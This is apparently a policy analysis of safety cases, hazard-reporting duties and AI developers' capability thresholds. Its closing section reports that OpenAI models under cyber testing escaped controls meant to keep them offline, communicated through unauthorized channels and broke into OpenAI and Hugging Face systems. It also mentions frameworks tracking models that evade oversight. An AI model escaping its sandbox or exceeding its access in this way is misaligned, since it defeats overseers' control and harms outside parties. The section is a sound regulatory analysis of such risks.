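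BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's makers, began the safety case in 2001 and completed the first two of its three phases. A project team at the ministry did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said the work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The personnel at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had no part in it, and very few knew the safety case existed.

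BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified". H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was both open and unclassified. The review found that the company deliberately did not tell the ministry how much was unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the company's reports. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". BAE Systems (2009) accepted responsibility for its failings and apologised.

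The safety case also described an aircraft that differed from the real one, as the Military Aviation Authority explains.

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay around the duct had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It ran throughout the flight to supply the air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
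| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The people compiling the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew. A long record is evidence of safety, but the fleet had carried permanent refuelling equipment for fewer than half of those years. There had also been warnings, including a hot-air duct that burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was finished.

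XV230 was therefore lost mainly to a known hazard that nobody had assessed properly. Nobody had listed the overflow as a way a fire could start, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from that valve and run back into the fuselage.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he has since called "invaluable". He recommended doing the work in-house, giving front-line crews a major role and using the name "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. According to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority.

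### Grenfell Tower

Under England's building regulations, external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire". The rule sets a goal without naming any material or test. Builders usually relied on Approved Document B, the government's guidance on meeting the fire safety requirements. For tall buildings, it accepted outer surfaces rated "Class 0", a rating based on small-scale tests of how readily a surface burns. An aluminium composite panel has two thin metal sheets around a core. Its surface could pass those tests even if the core was polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

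In 2001 the Building Research Establishment tested such panels for the government on a large rig. The fire spread so violently that the testers stopped the test within minutes. Officials did not publish the result, and Class 0 stayed in the guidance.

Brian Martin, the civil servant later responsible for the guidance, accepted at the public inquiry that the panels would have complied with the guidance at the time but not with the legal requirement, according to Inside Housing's *Recommendation to review guidance following catastrophic test on Grenfell-style cladding*. Asked why the details had not come out, he said he thought "it just got forgotten and fell between the gaps". He denied that anybody in the department or at the testing body would have deliberately concealed the details.

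On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread to panels of this type, which contractors had fitted during a recent refurbishment. Seventy-two people died. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) repeats the inquiry's earlier finding that the polyethylene-cored panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast. The inquiry also confirmed that the walls had not met the functional requirement.

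The 2024 report blamed "decades of failure" by central government and the construction industry to look into combustible walls and act on what they knew. It also found that the manufacturers of the panels and insulation had misled the market about how their products behaved in fire. The architect and contractors had not properly checked whether the walls were safe, and the local authority's building control officers had not stopped them.

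Officials and the panels' manufacturer knew of this hazard, but the guidance did not exclude it. The panels were unlawful on a building like Grenfell from the start, but in practice people treated the guidance as the rule, and Class 0 was a poor proxy for whether a wall resists fire. A supporter of goal-based regulation could fairly say that the prescriptive part failed. But builders and inspectors need something they can check, so a broad goal will usually lead to guidance of this kind, which somebody has to keep up to date.

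The time to control depends on what counts as public evidence. Fires in towers abroad with similar cladding had been in the news since at least 2012. In December 2018, the government responded to the failure of a goal-based rule by adding a specific one, a ban on combustible materials in the external walls of new residential blocks over 18 metres tall. This was the first binding control aimed at the hazard, and it came about six years after the 2012 news reports and more than seventeen years after the unpublished test.

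### Deepwater Horizon and the accident records

Detailed rules have failed just as badly. On 20 April 2010 gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The crew had lowered the pressure in the well to test whether the cement at the bottom was holding, and had misread the result. Federal rules dealt at length with preventing blowouts but did not require this test or explain how to interpret it.

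The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore deaths per hour worked were more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. Paterson describes the calls that followed for the United States to adopt safety cases. He also discusses an objection from the law professor Rena Steinzor, who argued that BP's familiarity with the British system may have contributed to its attitude to risk in the Gulf. Paterson accepts that a 2007 HSE review of how well platforms maintained their equipment raised doubts about the British system, but he thinks it is basically sound and needs improvement.

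The commission's figure is striking, but it does not isolate the effect of safety cases, because the European total covers different systems.

| Country | Main approach | Disaster that led to reform |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Operators need an accepted safety case | Piper Alpha, 1988: 167 deaths |
| Norway | Goal-setting rules that companies apply through their own control systems; the regulator does not formally accept a safety case | Alexander L. Kielland, 1980: 123 deaths |
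| United States | Detailed rules, with compulsory safety management programmes since 2011 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010: 11 deaths |

The countries also count offshore deaths differently. HSE excluded aviation accidents from its figures, so it recorded no offshore deaths for the year from April 2009, even though a helicopter returning from a North Sea platform crashed on 1 April and killed sixteen people. Differences in drilling activity, water depth, union strength and the number of inspectors complicate the comparison further.

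A low injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of disaster because it mostly reflects common accidents, such as falls and crushed fingers, which have different causes from explosions. On the day of the blowout, company managers were visiting Deepwater Horizon partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work.

Disasters are too rare to settle whether a safety law works. Suppose a country has one every 25 years on average, and a new law halves that rate. The chance of going twenty years without a disaster would be about 45% under the old law and 67% under the new one. Such a period would therefore be weak evidence that the new law works, since it is only about one and a half times as likely under the new law as under the old one.

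In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a committee of the Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies, found the usual contrast between "prescriptive" and "performance-based" rules too crude. It instead classified rules by whether they require a particular action or a result, and by whether they concern one component of a problem or the whole of it. A rule about one component may specify a type of valve, for example, or the pressure that a valve has to withstand. A rule about the whole problem may require a company to run a safety management programme, or hold the company responsible for any accident.

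The committee found none of these designs best in general, because the choice depends on the hazard, what companies can do and whether the regulator can check their work. A fixed valve requirement suits a small firm with a familiar problem, while a management programme suits a complex plant only if inspectors can tell whether a well-written programme is also a good one. The committee also warned that accident records seldom show whether a rule prevents catastrophes. Its conclusion fits the offshore evidence, which supports the broad European approach more than the American one but can't show how much safety cases contributed.

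### Critics and defenders

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe instead.

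The Nimrod's safety case is a good example of what worries her. Haddon-Cave makes a similar complaint about *goal structuring notation*, a type of diagram in which the top box usually states that the system is safe and the boxes below support that claim. He has seen diagrams yards long and warns that their complexity can give false comfort. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, advised him that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they are not. This is a sensible change, but new wording alone will not remove the bias, because the author of a "Risk Case" may still want permission to fly.

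Charles Woolfson, a researcher at the University of Glasgow, was more concerned with power. He argued in the 1990s that goal-setting had left oil companies with "a high degree of discretion" over safety. He said an industry task force had worked with officials on a list of regulations to cut, and that companies resisted any specific target as old-fashioned. He also claimed that the industry was "massaging" its injury figures, and that even so, the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not improved significantly since Piper Alpha.

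Woolfson's evidence on lobbying is a reason to distrust the industry's own account of its progress. His injury rates are weaker evidence about safety cases, because safety cases are meant to prevent major accidents and he was writing only a few years after the new system began. For the same reasons, a fall in injuries is limited evidence that the system works.

The consultants Thompson and Taylor (2018) write in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that offshore safety cases can run to 800 or 1,000 pages and that many people now see them as a "tick box" exercise. Britain's safety case rules grew from 17 regulations in 1992 to 41 in 2015. Operators must also include details such as washbasins and room lighting, which have little to do with explosions. Thompson and Taylor want shorter documents that offshore workers can use. They say it is widely accepted that writing a safety case during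 design reduces the risk of major accidents, but they give no figures.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins defended the approach to an American audience in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012). He argued that the document is only one part of a system that also needs worker involvement, a general duty of care, and a competent, independent regulator to challenge the document. Wilkinson had made much the same argument ten years earlier and gave examples of dangers that operators found while writing their cases. One operator discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes. Another moved its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge. Wilkinson admitted that some poor installations have safety cases that make them look better than they are, which is why he wanted inspectors to visit.

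By this standard the Nimrod's safety case lacked most of what makes the system work. The manufacturer wrote it, the crews knew nothing about it and the independent adviser did not read the reports. The defence is persuasive, but it can't be tested if every failure is blamed on doing safety cases badly. Haddon-Cave points out that the faults were not limited to the armed forces. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, including from a railway inspector who called the use of outside consultants to produce safety cases "completely ineffective". Cullen reported in 2001, the year work began on the Nimrod's safety case.

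Regulators can learn from such failures, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors. A fixed rule that forbade the ministry to accept a safety case with unclassified hazards could also have helped. It would have blocked the handover in 2004, because H73 was still unclassified, and applying it would have required no engineering judgement. But the project team could have met that rule by rating the hazard "Tolerable", as it later did, and only a competent reviewer could have told the team that the rating was wrong.

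## Duties to report hazards found after sale

British officials did not publish the results of the 2001 cladding test, and builders kept installing the panels. Laws on dangerous products often try to prevent such silence with a *reporting duty*, which requires whoever learns of a new danger to tell the regulator. The duty is meant to give the regulator the evidence to require a warning, arrange a recall or write a rule. It does not name hazards in advance or, by itself, make anyone improve the product. The United States has had such duties for medicines, chemicals and consumer products for decades, and lawmakers have recently begun to write similar ones for AI incidents.

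| | Medicines | Chemicals | Consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 21 CFR 314.80 | Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) |
| **Trigger** | A serious reaction that is missing from the label | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect, creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or breaks a safety rule |
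| **Deadline** | 15 calendar days | "Immediately", which the regulator reads as 30 calendar days | "Immediately", which the regulator reads as 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate |
| **Whose knowledge counts** | The company that holds the approval, and others named on the label | Anyone who makes, processes or distributes the chemical | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers, including what they would have known if they had taken due care |
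| **Penalty** | Loss of approval to sell the drug | Daily civil fines; prosecution for knowing or wilful violations | Civil fines up to a cap; prison for wilful violations |

### Reactions missing from the label

A drug can reach the market with dangers that its trials were too small to find. If it causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no cases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, therefore also relies on reports from ordinary use.

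The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a fast "alert report" for any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's current label, which includes the detailed information for doctors, does not list it or lists only a milder or less specific form. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis. A reaction missing from the label is unexpected even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it from the way the drug works.

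A drug's label is an enumerated list of known reactions, and the reporting duty covers reactions missing from it. The select agent list has the opposite effect, since its controls apply only to the pathogens it names. Once the company adds a reaction to the label, new cases go into routine reports, which it sends quarterly for the first three years after approval and then yearly.

This leaves a gap for listed reactions that become more common. If a contaminated batch made a listed allergic reaction ten times as frequent, each case would still be "expected" and would require an alert report only if it were unusually severe. FDA used to require fast reports of such increases but dropped the requirement in 1997.

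Companies must report a reaction whether or not they believe the drug caused it, except when the case comes from a study they ran after approval. The rule states that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug did harm. Companies must review safety information from any source, including foreign reports and unpublished papers, and promptly investigate every case that leads to an alert. FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to report or keep records. FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* describes a milder option, in which FDA inspects the company and takes enforcement action if it does not correct the problems.

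### Finding a signal

One report seldom proves that a drug caused a reaction, because sick people also have strokes and liver failure for other reasons. Regulators therefore look for reactions that appear unusually often in reports about one drug. A common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

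| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

**ratio = (12 ÷ 400) ÷ (500 ÷ 100,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6**

If the new drug were typical, about two of its 400 reports would mention liver failure, but twelve do.

Evans, Waller and Davis described the method in 2001. They counted a result as a signal if the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three reports, and a chi-squared test gave a value of at least 4, which made chance an unlikely explanation. (The value in the example is over 40.) A signal is only a reason to investigate. When they tried the method on 15 drugs new to the British market, they found 481 signals. About 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17% needed further investigation.

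Most reactions never reach the database, because doctors may not suspect the drug or may not have time to file a report. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found that typically about 94% of reactions went unreported. If 500,000 people take the drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, about 50 of them will suffer it. At that reporting rate, only about three cases will appear in the database, just enough for a signal.

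Under-reporting can distort the ratio because it varies between drugs and reactions. If it were uniform, it would shrink all the counts by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. A newspaper story about one drug may prompt doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. Reports of minor reactions can also obscure a serious one. If doctors sent in 800 extra reports of rashes from the new drug, liver failure would fall from 3% of its reports to 1%, and the ratio would fall from 6 to 2, although the drug would be just as dangerous to the liver.

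Relying on doctors to report side effects works worst for conditions that are already common, since a doctor who sees an elderly patient with a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its launch, because a clinical trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### DuPont and PFOA

Companies that sell industrial chemicals have no list of known reactions to check a new finding against. Under section 8(e), a company must judge whether its information points to a "substantial" risk, and a company that wants to keep selling a chemical has a reason to decide that the risk isn't substantial.

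DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged DuPont had information about the chemical's risks as early as 1981 and did not pass it on. According to Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*, EPA complained that DuPont had not disclosed what it knew about contamination at the plant or the results of studies into possible birth defects.

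EPA learned much of this from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of a local farmer whose cattle had died. Bilott obtained internal documents through the lawsuit and sent them to the agency in 2001. EPA filed two complaints in 2004. In December 2005, Nakayama asked the agency's appeals board to approve a settlement covering the four violations in those complaints and four more based on information that EPA had obtained later (*Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*, 2005).

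Without admitting liability, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, which EPA (2005) called its largest ever civil administrative penalty under any environmental law. The company also committed $6.25 million to environmental projects. BuildingGreen's *DuPont Fined by EPA* reports that $5 million of this was for research into whether nine DuPont products break down into PFOA, and the rest was for chemistry teaching in local schools.

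The penalty was a record, but it equaled roughly two days of DuPont's profit, which was about $2 billion that year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*, industry had by then used PFOA for fifty years, and researchers had found it in the blood of 95% of the Americans they tested.

Time to control, as defined earlier, begins with the first public evidence, which for DuPont's data was about 2001. It therefore excludes the twenty years when, according to EPA, the company had evidence that the regulator lacked. A reporting duty is meant to shorten this period, but here it failed. After the data became public, EPA and DuPont agreed in 2002 to a binding order to protect drinking water near the plant, but EPA did not set a national limit for PFOA in drinking water until April 2024.

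### The 24-hour rule

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates thousands of kinds of household goods, few of which need its approval before sale. Section 15(b) gives companies much less time to report than the other two laws do. Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) says that a company must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, even if it can't identify a defect or a cause. According to CPSC, the duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, and a report does not always lead to a recall.

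A company that is unsure whether it has to report may investigate for up to 10 working days, or longer if it can show that it needs the time. CPSC then presumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a firm is also deemed to know what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. Lawyers call this *imputed knowledge*. If two companies receive the same ambiguous complaint on Monday 1 June, and one takes the product apart while the other files the letter away, CPSC will treat both as knowing the same things on 15 June. This duty goes further than the recognized hazard test in workplace law, which requires the company or its industry to have recognized the danger.

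CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the maximum civil penalty at $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series. CPSC must adjust these amounts for inflation every five years, and the next adjustment was due by 1 December 2026, for violations from January 2027. Each product involved can count as a separate violation, so a company can reach the cap with 143 units. Additional units don't raise the maximum, which makes the civil penalty a weak deterrent for very large sellers. Knowing and wilful violations can also bring up to five years in prison.

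### Gree's dehumidifiers

Charley Loh and Simon Chu were the chief executive and chief administrative officer of Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers from its Chinese parent company. Mondaq's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* dates a customer's video of a burning unit to July 2012. By that September, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*, the two men and their companies had received several reports of dangerous units and knew that they had to tell CPSC immediately. They did not tell CPSC for at least six months and kept selling the dehumidifiers.

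The first recall came in September 2013. Gree paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016, and prosecutors indicted Loh and Chu in March 2019. Gree USA pleaded guilty and received a $500,000 fine in April 2023, as part of a $91 million criminal settlement with three Gree companies. It was the first corporate criminal case under the Act.

A jury convicted Loh and Chu in November 2023 of conspiracy and failure to report. On 16 June 2025 the judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, and Loh to 40 months and a $12,000 fine. No executive had gone to prison for failure to report before. Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) notes that both men have appealed. The recall notices link more than 450 fires to Gree's dehumidifiers, though the two men's companies sold only some of the recalled units.

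The threat of prison may deter better than a capped fine, because a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but executives have to serve a prison term themselves. However, the sentences came almost thirteen years after the video, and an executive deciding whether to report a hazard in 2012 had never seen anyone jailed for failing to do so.

Royal Sovereign, an air conditioner importer, did contact CPSC but gave it false information. According to Mondaq's *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026), the company told the agency in November 2010 that it knew of two fires and had stopped selling the product, when it knew of at least 16 and was still selling it. A woman died in another fire in 2016, but the product was not recalled until 2021. The company agreed to a $16.025 million civil penalty and pleaded guilty in August 2025. Morrison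 Foerster's *Air Conditioner Recall Leads to Second-Ever Corporate Criminal CPSA Resolution* (2025) counts this as the second corporate criminal case under the Act. In April 2026 a court also fined the company $8 million.

Johnson Health Tech Trading tried to fix its treadmills without reporting the problem. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) says the company received at least 874 reports of treadmills that stopped or changed speed unexpectedly, including 71 that involved injuries. The company changed production twice in 2021, but the incidents continued.

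| Product | Company's early evidence | First binding control | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | 1981, according to EPA | Order covering water near the plant, 2002 | About 21 years |
| Gree dehumidifiers | July 2012 | Recall, September 2013 | About 14 months |
| Royal Sovereign air conditioners | By November 2010 | Recall, 2021 | More than ten years |
| Horizon treadmills | March 2018 | Recall, October 2022 | About four and a half years |

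A recall counts as binding here, even when the company agreed to it voluntarily, because federal law forbids anyone to sell the recalled product. These intervals start with the company's own evidence, so they are longer than the time to control. The treadmill company may not have had enough evidence by March 2018 to be required to report. In all four cases, the authorities accused somebody of hiding a danger, so the cases don't show how quickly companies usually report.

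### CPSC in 2026

The penalties make the regulator appear strict. Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, promised greater consequences for repeat offenders. Johnson Health Tech had already paid two penalties for similar failures, and its new settlement requires annual audits and three years of sworn compliance reports. CPSC (2026) again publicised its criminal enforcement in October.

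CPSC has also lost staff and, for a time, most of its leadership. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions* reports that the agency's budget request for 2026 covered 459 full-time employees, compared with about 545 in 2024. President Trump removed three commissioners in May 2025 and another resigned that August, which left Peter Feldman as the only commissioner. The Senate has since confirmed two more, enough for a quorum, and Trump nominated Feldman for a new term on 10 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026).

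Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that some former employees fear the agency is weaker than ever. Recent large penalties do not disprove this, because they concern conduct from years ago. A regulator with fewer staff may still win old cases while missing new dangers, including those that companies fail to report, which nobody can count.

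According to CPSC, a federal judge in November 2026 dismissed Amazon's challenge to orders concerning more than 400,000 hazardous products. Much of the dispute was about whether the Act regulates Amazon when it stores and ships goods for other sellers. If it does, the reporting duty presumably applies to Amazon too. That may help with a different gap, because Amazon sees complaints and returns for products whose makers may be beyond the reach of American courts.

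### The incentive not to look

A reporting duty protects people only if the company looks for dangers and reports what it finds, and the regulator takes the report seriously. If each step happens 80% of the time, all three happen only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The last step is hard for a regulator like the FDA, which receives around two million reports a year, most of them describing reactions it already knows about.

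The duty also takes effect only after people have begun using the product. This matters more for PFOA, which lasts indefinitely in the environment, than for a treadmill, which its owner can unplug.

A worse problem, according to critics, is that a company with no evidence has nothing to report. As under the general duty clause, the company that checks for hazards bears the heavier burden. Section 8(e) does not require a company to pay for studies, but if it pays for an animal study that finds harm, it has to tell EPA, which may lead to regulation and lawsuits. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner similarly argued that manufacturers gain in injury lawsuits by not finding out whether their products are harmful, because victims have to prove that a product harmed them.

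FDA's duty to review and investigate partly prevents companies from avoiding knowledge of hazards, because a drug company can't lawfully ignore a report from a foreign hospital. Imputed knowledge goes further, because a company gains no advantage by leaving complaints unread. Both depend on somebody complaining first. A dehumidifier that catches fire draws complaints quickly, but people may never connect a cancer with a chemical they were exposed to twenty years earlier.

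Outsiders can also report hazards. In December 2025 the Justice Department sued Stanley Black & Decker over two products, including a demolition tool that could snap back at its user. Mondaq's *DOJ Files Complaint Against Stanley Black & Decker For Alleged Violations* reports the government's claim that the company reported the tool in May 2019 only after learning that a large retailer had already told CPSC about an injury. The government also alleges that the retailer had received at least 2,500 returned tools, many of them broken. These allegations show why it helps to put the same duty on several companies in the supply chain, since a company takes a greater risk by not reporting a hazard when another may report it first. However, retailers rarely see a manufacturer's laboratory results, and DuPont's documents reached EPA only because of a lawsuit.

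Lower penalties for late reports can get companies to disclose evidence they already hold. In 1991 EPA offered chemical companies reduced fines, capped at $1 million each, if they searched their files and handed in what they should have reported under section 8(e). They submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. This suggests that the ordinary duty had worked poorly and that many companies had looked for dangers but kept the results to themselves. But an amnesty can't produce a study that nobody has done, and companies that expect another amnesty have less reason to report on time.

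The most direct way to find slow or hidden harms is to make companies test for them. Since 2007, the FDA has been able to order new safety studies of drugs already on sale, and the EPA can order tests of chemicals. Before using either power, officials have to suspect a danger or notice that nobody has checked for one.

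## AI capability thresholds as hazard lists

AI developers choose which dangers to test their models for, and three of the leading companies publish their choices as enumerated lists. These are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models built by its Google DeepMind laboratory. Each company writes its own list, tests its own models against it and decides when to amend it.

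### What the lists name

One of the listed dangers is *misalignment*, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| **Named dangers** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons; automated AI research; misalignment in high-stakes settings |
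| **What the levels trigger** | Security for the model's weights, and safeguards before release; a safety case too at "critical" levels | At "High", safeguards before deployment; at "Critical", safeguards during development as well | Assessment in regular Risk Reports, and safeguards that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry |
| **Who can change the list** | Google's internal governance bodies, after a review at least once a year | OpenAI's leadership, advised by a safety group and overseen by a board committee | The board, after consulting a trust that helps choose its members |
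| **A danger not on the list** | Triggers nothing under the framework | Triggers nothing, though OpenAI studies some unlisted dangers | Triggers nothing automatically, though a Risk Report may discuss it |

Google treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as safe enough to develop and release, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm. This reasoning holds only if Google's list of hazards is complete. Google says it keeps looking for other severe risks, and it has separate rules for lesser ones. OpenAI also studies a second tier of "research categories", including long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, but doesn't set levels for them.

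Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, openly argues that its analysis leaves out nothing important. Its case on misalignment rests on eight claims, one of which is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Nobody can prove this claim, but outside reviewers can challenge it.

### One threshold from definition to response

Google calls its main thresholds *critical capability levels*. A model reaches the cyberattack level if it would help attackers enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI.

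Google runs *early warning evaluations*, tests based on particular attack scenarios, to find out how close a model is to a capability threshold. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to see what a determined attacker could get it to do. Google does a full assessment before a model's first release outside the company, and another if a later version is much more capable.

Google also sets an *alert threshold* slightly below the critical level, because a model could cross that level between assessments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reaches the critical level when it completes 16 of 20 test attacks, and that models typically gain three between assessments. An alert at 13 is low enough, because a model that scores 12 today should score no more than 15 next time. If models start gaining six between assessments, the alert has to drop to 10. The framework gives no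 actual scores, so outsiders can't check whether the margin is wide enough.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google consults experts and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves applying safeguards, but if Google thinks the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

At the critical level, Google recommends stronger security for the model's weights, such as background checks on staff and exercises that simulate attacks by well-resourced intruders. It also develops safeguards for the product, which may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring accounts for misuse. Staff then write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must agree before the model is released to outside users. Unlike the safety case for an oil platform, which HSE must accept, Google's does not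 need a regulator's acceptance.

For cyberattacks and the other kinds of misuse, Google requires the product safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company. Its own staff may use the model and continue developing it without them.

### Additions and removals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main dangers, but the company dropped that category in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and watching for violations after release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Under the new criteria, a tracked danger must be measurable, and its harm must be sudden or irreversible. Political persuasion fits these criteria poorly because it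 usually works gradually.

Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its list, meaning the misuse of a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2025) said the entry built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google still calls the entry exploratory.

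The two companies disagreed about whether manipulation belonged on a list of severe dangers, and nothing required them to agree. OpenAI has since named harmful manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new legal requirements. That document also covers loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. But OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

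Google DeepMind and OpenAI both removed autonomy from their main lists. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists it as one of four original domains in May 2024, and OpenAI's first framework also tracked it. OpenAI moved it to the research categories. Google's closest current entry is one of the *tracked capability levels* it introduced in April 2026 for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches this level if it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control.

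Anthropic has changed the role of its capability thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 the company dropped this unilateral promise and relied more on published safety goals and Risk Reports.

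As part of its explanation, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the danger was low, but passing them didn't show that the danger was high. Anthropic also gave outsiders a larger role. It says that in April the trust gained the power to request external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. By August the company had also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

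### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

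The models were working as *agents*, meaning they could use tools and take actions as well as write text. According to OpenAI, they communicated through channels they were not authorized to use and took actions that conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks.

OpenAI's list already included cyberattacks, and the company's rating of the danger was roughly right. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at the High level, which includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. One could argue that the July attack met the second condition, depending on how well protected Hugging Face was. But an unreleased research model, not Sol, was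 mainly responsible for the attack.

The rating mattered because it determined when safeguards were required. A High model needs them before deployment, and only a Critical model also needs them during development. The models in July were still being tested, so the thresholds made little provision for what happened. The danger was listed but arose in a way the list did not cover, and naming it was not enough, as with the tsunami at Fukushima.

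The test also created some of the danger. To learn how well a model can attack, a developer has to let it try, often with its refusals reduced. Capability thresholds depend on such tests, so they need rules for running them safely.

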